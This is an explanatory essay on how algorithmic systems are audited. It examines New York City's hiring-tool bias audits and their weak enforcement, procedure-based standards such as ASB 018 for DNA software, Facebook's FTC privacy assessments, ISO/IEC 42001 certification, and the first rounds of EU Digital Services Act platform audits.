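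An auditor could narrow the range with little extra work by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend this, but the law does not require it. If the auditor in the example disclosed that the tool had selected 25 of the 50, then at worst all 25 rejected applicants belonged to the group and none of the 25 selected applicants did. The table compares the three calculations. The middle row assumes that the group makes up a fifth of the unknown applicants, or 10 of the 50, because it makes up a fifth of the known ones.

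| What the auditor assumes or knows about the 50 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any of them could belong to the group | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| A fifth of them belong to the group | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Any could belong, but the tool selected exactly 25 | 0.72 | 1.12 |

### Why auditors found the work difficult

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023, so their study covers only the law's first months. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but didn't think it worked well. Their most common practical problem was getting the data. The vendor usually holds it, but the vendor wasn't the auditor's client and had no duty under the law, so the auditor had to persuade it to help. Some ran into nondisclosure agreements between the vendor and the employer. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors to get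 what a proper audit needed.

There was also little guidance on choosing data. The same auditor said somebody acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but that the firm would never do it. Auditors are not supposed to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some still inferred it from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the US population is roughly half male and half female.

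Clients could be hard to convince. Some first insisted they must have supplied the wrong data. Others believed their software couldn't be biased because they had never recorded anyone's ethnicity or gender, but without those records nobody could check for bias.

The interviewees disagreed about what made an auditor independent. The law rules out a financial interest in the result, but several auditors had existing relationships with their clients, and some sold them advice on fixing problems. One thought working closely with a client on its data improved the audit. Others thought anyone who gave advice was no longer an auditor, and two would not call themselves auditors for that reason. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the independent auditor.

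Still, several auditors saw some benefit. One said that clients had begun to think about how they used AI and to keep a single document describing each system. Another compared the law to the first pancake in a batch, which always comes out badly but has to come first. They sold audits and related services, so they had reason to speak well of the law, but having to ask what a tool does could plausibly lead some companies to reconsider using it.

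### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's summary, the review judged enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies.

Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, an auditing firm that stands to gain if the city enforces the law more strictly. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. DCWP declined to investigate them all fully, so it isn't known how many were real breaches. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled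 by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. DCWP had therefore looked at employers that had made some effort to comply, and the comparison doesn't show what the rest were doing.

DCWP otherwise relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer. Even if every call had reached DCWP, most applicants would have had nothing to report, because they can't see whether an employer used a covered tool or how much weight the employer gave to the score.

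In its reply, DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Limited resources are a fair explanation from a city agency with many other laws to enforce. But the lack of evidence is a weak defense, because an agency that hardly looks will find little whether or not employers comply. According to DLA Piper, DCWP also hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it decided whether there had been a violation.

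According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely tried it. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. If they were right, the drafters would deserve much of the blame. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers repeat their audits every year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. It would not study why there were so few complaints or set up a process for finding violations without them.

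### What changed in 2026

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner at the start of 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that he has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. The alert advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described the new administration's AI strategy, which emphasises enforcing existing laws.

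This could remove the excuse about resources, but it is less clear how much of it has reached Local Law 144. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still telling employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that enforcement could tighten quickly if DCWP carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. The City Council has passed a new law, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithms and automated employment decision tools affect the city's own employees but does not amend Local Law 144.

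### Faults of this law and faults of audits in general

More than half of the published audits reported at least one low ratio, so most were not performative in the sense of being guaranteed a good result. The law's larger failure was that it didn't require employers to act on a low ratio or even explain it. Employers that published no ratio at all also ran little risk of a fine. Whether these failures count against audits in general depends on how far a better law could have prevented them.

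Better drafting could have prevented many of these problems. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. That would remove much of the uncertainty behind null compliance. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and would have the city publish all the reports in one place, in a standard format. They would also have auditors measure disparities across the full range of scores, including at the employer's cut-off, where they may be worse than at the median. None of these changes needs a new auditing technique. Wright and colleagues also suggest that a city could set a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any such floor would be arbitrary. The city would then have to decide what an employer below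 the floor must do.

Missing data would remain a problem under almost any law, because some applicants will not want to state their race, and guessing it from their names introduces errors. Small groups would also remain a problem. Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and in Wright and colleagues' collection this removed 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous applicants. The city could abolish the exemption, but a ratio based on a few people would mean very little.

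An audit of a single tool also can't show whether an employer hires fairly. A company might use one program to rank CVs and another to score interviews, with a recruiter making the final decision. If each stage had an impact ratio of 0.9 for the same group, all three would pass the four-fifths rule, but the group's overall ratio would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold. An auditor could catch this by following applicants through the whole process, but that would be much more work than the law requires.

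The hardest problem to fix is that companies have a reason to avoid learning what an audit would show. O'Neil's clients had worried about losing "plausible deniability" even before New York required audits, and compulsory publication gave them more to worry about because anyone who might sue could read the results. Wright and colleagues note that employers have no safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those that publish honestly. Such protection might bring more bad results into the open, but broad protection would also make it harder for rejected applicants to win a case.

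Cunningham and Witt explain that Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027, draws on New York's but requires only notices, not bias audits. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to test their tools, though those that would rather not know whether their tools are biased can still decline to.

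## How can an audit meet its standard without showing whether the system works?

Many audit standards are looser than New York City's law, which at least specified the figure auditors had to calculate. Their drafters start from a goal, such as that a lender's software should judge borrowers correctly, and turn it into requirements general enough for many organisations. Each organisation then produces a document for each requirement, and the auditor confirms that the document exists and covers the subject. The auditor can check every document without learning how often the software is wrong.

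Suppose a standard contains the requirement "the system is tested for accuracy", and the invented bank from earlier has software that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. The bank could offer any of three pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | What the auditor learns | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that staff test every model before launch | The bank has promised to test | Nobody may have run the test |
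| The bank's own report, with 92% of predictions correct on 5,000 old loans | Somebody ran a test and it came out well | The bank chose the loans, and may have built the software on the same ones |
| The auditor's retest on 5,000 recent loans, with 81% correct | How well the predictions held up for recent borrowers | The bank has no repayment record for the people it refused |

An auditor could accept any of these, because the requirement doesn't specify who must run the test, on which cases, or how good the result must be. The 81% would satisfy it even if the bank's loan officers had reached 88% without the software. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes a security expert making the same point about passwords. One reviewer checks that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while another tries to set a weak one.

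Drafters of standards often require documents because they are easy to check, and two auditors will usually agree on whether one exists. Drafters also can't write a single accuracy test that suits both a small lender and a hospital, so they leave some of the judgement to the organisation. This becomes a problem when the organisation doesn't have to write down what it decided.

### Software that interprets mixed DNA

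Forensic laboratories offer an unusually well-documented example. A sample from a crime scene often contains several people's DNA, and American labs increasingly use probabilistic genotyping software to work out whether a suspect's is among it. The software produces a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same result if the suspect did not

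A ratio of 1,000 means the result is a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed DNA than if they didn't. It doesn't mean the odds of guilt are a thousand to one. Before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong estimate can greatly change the ratio. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that labs had used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

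A lab must run its own tests of the software before using it on real cases. In 2020 a standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, which specifies what these tests must cover. The tests are internal audits, since the lab will be the user, but an outside auditor working to the same wording would have the same freedom as the lab. In a 2023 case, a federal court counted compliance with ASB 018 in favour of letting the jury see the software's output.

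*Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, published in April 2026, examined how little a lab could do and still comply with ASB 018. The researchers found five test reports in a public repository, all for STRmix, from labs in New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. They listed every requirement in the standard that contained the word "shall" and read each as permissively as its wording allowed. For example, labs must perform "sufficient" studies to address variability, and the researchers accepted any test with at least two samples that captured one source of variability. On this reading all five reports complied, including three completed before the standard existed. The researchers then compared the reports with the purposes stated in the standard and its fact sheet.

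The most serious gap concerned analysts' mistakes. In one New York test, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software wrongly excluded true contributors from several such mixtures. The Palm Beach and Maryland labs avoided this problem by giving the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. ASB 018 allows this because it has separate requirements for accuracy and user inputs. A lab can measure accuracy with correct inputs, then change an input to see how the ratio changes, without finding out how often an analyst's mistake leads to a wrong answer.

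The labs also avoided defining failure. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly linked up to 1.3% of non-contributors to a sample (false positives) and missed up to 16% of true contributors. The lab concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it hadn't stated beforehand what rates it expected, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the software. The standard defines validation as a check against "predetermined specifications" but doesn't require labs to write any. In New York, one report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and another argued that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain odd results, though the lab hadn't tested whether analysts did.

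None of the five reports ruled out any type of DNA sample because of the errors it found, although finding such limits is a main purpose of the tests. These limits can decide a case. Federal courts in California and New York have excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the labs had validated. If a lab never sets a range, a defence lawyer can't argue that a sample falls outside it.

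The study has limits. Its authors estimate that about 100 such reports exist for STRmix, so the five they examined may not be typical, and an accreditation body might read the standard more strictly than they did. Two of them frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. They also didn't test STRmix itself, which may work well on most samples. But a judge who hears only that a lab complied with ASB 018 learns very little about whether the software works well.

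More precise drafting would fix much of the problem. The researchers recommend that standards name who must act, set a minimum amount of work and require the intermediate steps, such as writing down the range of cases before choosing the test samples. Labs could still use different thresholds. The bank's requirement might become, "Before launch, someone outside the team that built the model tests it on at least 2,000 randomly chosen recent applications, against an error limit that the bank has already set in writing." The bank could no longer satisfy it with a policy document or a test on loans it had picked.

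### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook's privacy assessments show what can happen when a company writes the criteria itself, although they were not audits of AI. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook to set up a privacy programme and obtain an independent assessment of it every two years for 20 years. Gray quotes David Vladeck, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, as saying that auditors would make sure companies kept the promises in their privacy policies.

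Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, whose first assessment covered the six months to 11 February 2013. Facebook (2013) told the FTC that a team of 13 had spent 15 weeks at its headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. PwC questioned staff, observed procedures and inspected records. But it judged the privacy programme against "company-specific" criteria that Facebook's management had developed, and stated that it was not responsible for Facebook's compliance with privacy law. In a later letter, Facebook (2015) described the programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC left out subsidiaries that Facebook ran independently, except where they used Facebook's controls.

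Gray calls such assessments potentially circular because the assessor certifies a programme on the basis of management's assertion that it is reasonable. This is a little unfair to PwC, since the assertion is what this type of engagement examines, and PwC did collect evidence about it. The stronger complaint is that Facebook chose what to assert. Gray points out that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from something a company overlooked or failed to disclose properly, and a company is unlikely to have written a control for a risk it overlooked.

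The Cambridge Analytica affair exposed this weakness. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a survey app that about 270,000 people used. The app also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan sold the data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, in breach of Facebook's terms. EPIC, which sued to obtain the assessments, notes that the one for 2013 to 2015 covers the period when Kogan developed the app, and that the next covers the period when Facebook discovered the transfer.

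PwC gave a favourable opinion both times. Its report of 12 April 2017 covered the two years to 11 February 2017. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes PwC's opinion that the privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. According to EPIC, both reports recorded that Facebook required developers to agree to its policies before they could use certain tools to access its data. An assessor could confirm that developers had agreed to the policies without establishing whether they followed them, which was what mattered in Kogan's case.

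PwC had noticed something similar in 2013. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that Facebook required phone and device manufacturers to be certified before they could access its data, but showed PwC little evidence that it checked the manufacturers' claims. PwC noted this as a caveat but still gave a favourable opinion. The FTC therefore had a warning about device makers about five years before the press reported on their access.

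PwC's next assessment, covering 2017 to February 2019, did find that Facebook had not effectively implemented the required safeguards, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the scandal was public, so PwC knew where to look and had more reason to look hard.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new terms, which the FTC says a judge approved on 23 April 2020. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) sets out the privacy programme, which also covers WhatsApp, in much more detail than before, leaving Facebook less room to choose its own criteria. The assessor must look for gaps, identify the evidence behind each finding and explain why that evidence is enough. The assessor may not base any finding primarily on management's assertions. Facebook must disclose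 all material facts to the assessor, who must give the FTC any working documents it asks for within ten days. Facebook still selects the assessor, subject to approval by the FTC and a committee of independent directors.

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under these terms, which covered the six months to April 2021. MLex reports that Protiviti concluded in its 230-page report that "substantial additional work is required". Protti (2021), a Facebook privacy chief, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement had already improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach. One would hope for criticism like Protiviti's under stricter rules, but we can't tell whether the rules caused it, because the assessor and much of the programme were also new, and PwC had already found fault under the old order.

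### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Companies can seek certification for how they manage AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to govern AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, monitor its performance, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) group the standard with guidance intended mainly for internal use, but outside certifiers also audit companies against it.

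A certificate means that the management system met the standard's requirements, within a stated scope, when the certifier examined it. The certifier should interview staff and sample records to check that people follow the company's policies, so a company that bought template policies and ignored them ought to fail. But the certifier doesn't have to test any models, and the certificate doesn't show that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe.

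At the invented bank, women's approval rate was nine percentage points below that of men with comparable finances. If the bank had set a limit of ten points, recorded its reasons and measured the gap every quarter, it could probably get the certificate without changing anything. If it had set a limit of three points, the certifier should ask what it did when it measured a gap of nine. The certificate is therefore some evidence that the bank keeps to its own limits, but almost no evidence that those limits are good. The bank could also have sought certification for only the department that runs its customer chatbot, leaving the loan software outside the audit.

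Another security expert whom Gray quotes compares this kind of certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the certifier confirms that the company cleared it. He would be more willing to trust a company with sensitive data if it published the height of the bar. To learn how demanding a certification was, a customer can ask for the scope of the certificate, the list of the standard's controls that the company left out, and the limits it set for itself.

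### Why check procedures at all?

Measuring results instead of checking procedures can also mislead auditors when failures are rare. If a system makes a catastrophic error once in 100,000 uses, an auditor who watches 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of seeing no error at all. Checking whether the operator has a working shutdown procedure, and whether staff have practised it, could reveal more.

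Other results may come too late or not at all. The bank won't know for years whether many of its borrowers repay, and by then it may have replaced the software. In DNA casework, the lab may never learn for certain who contributed to a sample. It can count its errors only in tests with samples it has mixed itself, so everyone else depends on the lab having designed those tests well. People can also dispute results, as the developer of COMPAS disputed ProPublica's findings.

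The Facebook case supports this defence. Much of the harm happened after the data had left Facebook, so an auditor who measured only what Facebook's systems did could have missed it. A good process auditor would have asked who checked what developers did with the data, and might have exposed the weakness before Kogan's app collected anything. PwC's assessments were poor process audits on this point, which is a reason to improve such audits. Kim and colleagues add that problems found early are usually easier and cheaper to fix.

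The defence assumes that good procedures lead to good results, but there is little evidence for this. Kim and colleagues call it a widely accepted premise and say that testing it properly would take long studies across several fields. It seems most plausible when a procedure directly prevents a specific error. For example, if two people must approve every change to the bank's cut-off, one careless employee can't alter it alone. A fairness committee's four meetings can prevent unfair results only if the committee sees the figures and can act on them.

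### Attempts to check both

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) proposed the "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets the requirements of a particular law or other framework. The auditor works from published criteria, and must be able to verify whether the system meets each one and give an unambiguous opinion on it. The auditor must also have standardised training and accreditation, and at least some of the results must be public. The researchers work with BABL AI, a firm that has used the method for audits under New York's hiring law.

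The framework allows both direct assessment and indirect verification. In direct assessment, the auditor tests the system or interviews the people it affects. In indirect verification, the company tests the system, and the auditor judges whether the tests and the procedures behind them were good enough. Lam and colleagues accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, but they built their own procedures around verification. They argue that verification is more efficient for companies with internal audit teams, and that auditors who run a test themselves may lack the distance to criticise it.

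That last argument has some merit, but it would equally support hiring one outside firm to run the tests and another to check them. When the company runs them, it keeps control over the evidence. Clear criteria don't solve this by themselves. The demand for an unambiguous opinion would rule out "address accuracy" as a criterion but easily allow "the company has a signed accuracy report." The framework would also let an auditor verify most of the company's tests and repeat a few, chosen without warning. That would cost much less than repeating them all, and the company would have a reason to do every test properly because it wouldn't know which ones the auditor would repeat.

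*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* later used the proposal's demand for verifiable criteria to explain what is wrong with words such as "address" and "consider". Kim and colleagues build on the proposal more directly. They prefer the term "assurance" for an evaluation that covers both how an organisation built a system and what the system does. Their assessors interview everyone from managers to the people affected, examine data, models and test results, and rate each stage of the work against a description of good practice. The assessors' report must recommend improvements.

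Kim and colleagues tried this method on a tool that tags business documents at a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report that the method was usable in both organisations and identified problems specific to each system. These results are encouraging for a prototype, but the researchers applied the method themselves, and the experts could judge only how effective it looked. Nobody has yet shown that an agency that uses it makes better decisions about people who apply for housing assistance.

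## Are the European Union's audits of large online platforms more effective?

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Unlike New York City's law, it requires companies to answer their auditors' recommendations and to send every report to a regulator that can impose large fines. Many of the audited duties, such as publishing terms and conditions in every EU language, have little to do with AI, but auditors still have to assess AI systems because these companies use algorithms to rank posts, place adverts and remove illegal content.

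### What the law requires

Article 37 of the Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the platform to pay for the audit and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards. Although the platform chooses its own auditor, the fee can't depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years running.

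The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to produce an implementation report, which sets out what it will do or explains why it won't follow a recommendation. Under the Act (Council of the EU, 2022), the platform must send the audit and implementation reports to the European Commission and its national regulator, and publish them within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential material only from the public versions.

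The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach a separate conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that breaches one of 80 duties therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that breaches all 80.

Auditors need "reasonable assurance" for each conclusion, which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. Before deciding how much to test, they have to estimate the risks that the platform will break the rule, that its own checks will miss the breach, and that the auditor will miss it too. Financial auditors often multiply these risks together. If a breach has a 50% chance of arising and the company's checks would miss 40% of breaches, there is a 20% chance of an uncaught breach before the auditor starts. To reduce the risk of wrongly passing the platform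 to 5%, the auditor would have to catch three-quarters of those uncaught breaches. The regulation sets no maximum for this risk, so two auditors could claim reasonable assurance after very different amounts of work.

The regulation also gives platforms some influence over the standard, because auditors have to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor itself. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that Facebook's threshold was seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the person for 24 hours. An auditor might think this far too lenient, but if Facebook kept to its threshold, the regulation steers the auditor towards a conclusion of "positive with comments". PwC's privacy assessments of Facebook had a similar weakness.

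Auditors must test the platform's internal controls. They need to test whether the platform actually complies, including how its algorithms behave, only if they have reasonable doubts or think such tests are necessary.

### What the auditors reported

Nineteen services published audits in the first round, at the end of 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting, and was the only one of the eight social media platforms not to use a Big Four accounting firm.

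KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares this round with the next. KPMG had done some of the audits itself, and it counted the auditors' opinions without repeating their tests.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
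| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025 only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive overall opinion, and only Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. The auditors appear willing to fail their clients, but readers can learn little from the overall opinion because one breach is enough to make it negative.

In 2025, platforms most often failed in their duty to tell people promptly what had happened to content they reported and how to challenge the decision. Auditors' conclusions on this duty were negative in 43% of cases, up from 15% the year before. Auditors also found many failures to prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", the expert organisations that regulators appoint to spot illegal content, and to suspend people who repeatedly misuse a platform. These findings are useful, and they cover things an auditor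 can check fairly easily, such as whether a message went out and how long it took.

Auditors were much less definite about the larger risks. The Act requires platforms to assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take effective measures against them. In 2025 auditors reached no conclusion in 18% of cases on the main risk-assessment duties, in 17% on the duty to reduce the risks, in 14% on protecting children, and in 24% on giving researchers access to public data.

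When auditors declined to reach a conclusion, it was usually because the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, EY declined to say whether Facebook had met 14 of its duties, including those on systemic risks and children, and KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. EY argued that the investigation might turn up significant evidence that EY hadn't seen. It also said that Facebook had cooperated fully and had not limited the auditor's work.

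EY's argument has some merit, since an auditor can hardly have a high level of confidence if a regulator may hold contrary evidence. The regulation also allows auditors to reach no conclusion if they explain why. But Holznagel points out that Article 37 doesn't expressly let auditors skip a duty because it is under investigation, and that such duties deserve extra attention. FTI examined X's handling of systemic risks while the Commission was investigating the same subject, and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments.

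These gaps also make the fall in negative conclusions harder to interpret. The percentages for positive, commented and negative conclusions add up to 100, so they leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor fails a platform on ten of 100 duties. If the Commission opens investigations into six of those ten the next year, and the auditor declines to conclude on them, the platform has four negatives out of 94 conclusions. Its failure rate drops from 10% to about 4%, although the platform has changed nothing.

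KPMG's figures don't show how much of the recorded fall arose this way, but some of it probably reflects real fixes. The audit Google (2025) published of its Play app store has a separate category for breaches already fixed, either during the audited period or under the implementation report. However, KPMG found limited evidence that platforms' fixes for handling reports of illegal content would last.

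Wikipedia's results show how the rankings can mislead. According to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published in KPMG's journal *Compact*, Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusions in 2024. In 2025 it had the highest share of negative conclusions of any service. But Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article, so failing one duty out of six could count as six failures.

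### How hard the auditors looked

Holznagel read most of the first reports and found little sign of ambitious testing. For instance, EY said it checked that Facebook confirmed receipt of complaints about illegal content by inspecting "a submission" and verifying that a confirmation went out. It didn't describe trying different kinds of complaint or sending many of them.

EY might have found a more serious problem with a simple test. Platforms must offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that when people chose this version on Facebook or Instagram, the choice didn't last. EY didn't mention the problem. Holznagel suggests that EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require. Under its contract with Meta, which owns both platforms, EY would not provide legal interpretations.

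EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG made a similar statement about TikTok, as did Deloitte about LinkedIn. EY did compare YouTube's published description of its recommendation system with the code and documentation, and found that the main factors matched. That is a worthwhile check of the description's accuracy, but it can't show whether the algorithm steers teenagers towards harmful videos.

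The regulation requires auditors to judge whether a platform has identified its risks properly and whether its measures work, partly by comparing the risks before and after those measures. But Holznagel found that auditors mostly reviewed how the platform had carried out its risk assessment.

X's 2026 risk assessment shows what such a review can miss. X is under investigation over sexual images of real people that its chatbot, Grok, may have generated without their consent. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that X acknowledged AI could make such images cheaper to produce, but that it mostly discussed images made elsewhere. An auditor could confirm that X had listed and scored this risk without asking why it said so little about its own chatbot.

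### When the Commission investigated the same duties

X is also the best case for comparing an auditor's conclusions with the regulator's, because it was the first platform the Commission fined under the Act. X replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm, for its second audit, which covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 (X, 2025). According to KPMG, every conclusion BDO reached on an individual duty was positive or positive with comments.

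In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. It found that X's public archive of adverts lacked essential information and was hard to access, and that the platform's verification badge misled users. Both findings concern duties within the scope of BDO's audit, but BDO had recorded no breach of either. The Commission had more time and stronger powers, and may have relied partly on evidence from before BDO's audit period. Still, an auditor should not need a regulator's powers to find that an archive the public can search is incomplete.

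BDO gave X a negative overall opinion, which KPMG attributes to the number of open Commission investigations. This is odd, because the regulation makes an overall opinion negative when at least one conclusion is negative, and BDO reached no negative conclusions. The opinion was also of little use to the Commission, which already knew about its own investigations.

In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on whether Facebook had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks. The European Commission later made a preliminary finding that Meta had done neither for scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, which it announced on 3 December 2026 in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Millions of these adverts had been seen billions of times in the EU, and the risk had remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk assessments.

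Meta can still contest the finding, which came more than two and a half years after the Commission opened its investigation in April 2024. An auditor that waits for an investigation to end before reaching a conclusion may therefore give none for several yearly reports in a row. An auditor that compared one year's risk assessment with the next might have noticed that little had changed.

Pornhub's auditor, FTI, was more critical. It found that Pornhub was failing to protect minors, and found the same again in 2026 after Pornhub refused to check the age of every visitor. Pornhub argued that age checks would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk, but FTI rejected this. Pornhub had to answer the audit publicly, but it could still refuse to change, because only a regulator or a court can force it to.

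### Big accounting firms and vague duties

Some researchers predicted shallow audits before any platform had published one. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) analysed the Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, along with the services that auditing firms advertised and what companies told officials during consultations. They warned that the large accounting firms would impose their standard procedures and displace more ambitious methods that researchers had developed, and that subcontracting, short deadlines and the firms' wide range of other business could weaken the audits further.

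Subcontracting helps because few firms understand accounting controls, recommendation algorithms and children's rights equally well. The regulation requires every firm involved to be independent, but they need only be competent as a group. Suppose an accounting firm hires a university laboratory to test how a platform ranks videos. The laboratory might find that new teenage users soon see videos about self-harm. The accounting firm would still decide whether the platform had breached its duties, and might have asked the laboratory only whether the published description of the algorithm was accurate. The audit report must at least state which firm was responsible for each part.

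Deadlines were tight in the first round. The regulation required auditors to finish their first report within a year of the start of the audit period. The YouTube audit published by Google (2024) covers 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, so the auditor, EY, had about three months to finish after the period ended, though it could do much of the work earlier.

The first reports fit the prediction fairly well. Big Four firms audited seven of the eight social media platforms, and their disclaimers about algorithms were very similar. FTI was more critical of X, but Holznagel allows that X may have complied less than the other platforms. Small auditors as well as large ones may also have commercial reasons to avoid antagonising a client that pays them.

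Auditors reasonably reply that nobody had told them what some of the duties meant. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the breadth of the law and calls for more guidance. Compact likewise says that the duty to protect children left much open to interpretation until the Commission published guidelines in July 2025. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared themselves with these guidelines in the 2026 round.

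Holznagel responds that auditors have to interpret the Act to assess compliance with it. Different firms might interpret it differently, but he sees this as a way of working out what the law should mean. FTI did some of this in the first round, when it ran readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear, and reported the benchmark it used.

Vague duties reasonably excuse auditors' caution about systemic risk, especially in the first year, but they don't explain why an auditor wouldn't try out a setting in an app. The new guidelines give auditors a benchmark for child safety. If they still avoid firm conclusions on that subject, unclear law will be a much less convincing explanation.

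### Is this better than New York's system?

The European design fixes several of the faults in New York's law:

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Employers whose use of software meets a disputed definition | Services on a public list |
| Who receives the reports | Nobody automatically | The Commission and a national regulator |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
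| After a bad result | No duty to act or explain | One month to set out measures or justify refusing |
| What the public sees | Impact ratios | An opinion on each duty, with reasons |

The EU's public list of designated services makes the biggest practical difference. In New York, an outsider can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law. In the EU, KPMG could identify Temu, an online marketplace, and XNXX, a pornography site, as the only two services that hadn't published a report by December 2025. Neither was necessarily late. The Commission designated Temu at the end of May 2024. Temu then had four months before the audited period began, a year to complete the audit and three months to publish it, so its deadline was about the end of December 2025.

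The fines are also much larger. A company with annual turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €600 million. A company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the Commission reaches a final decision (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). LinkedIn, for instance, stopped letting advertisers target people based on sensitive personal data.

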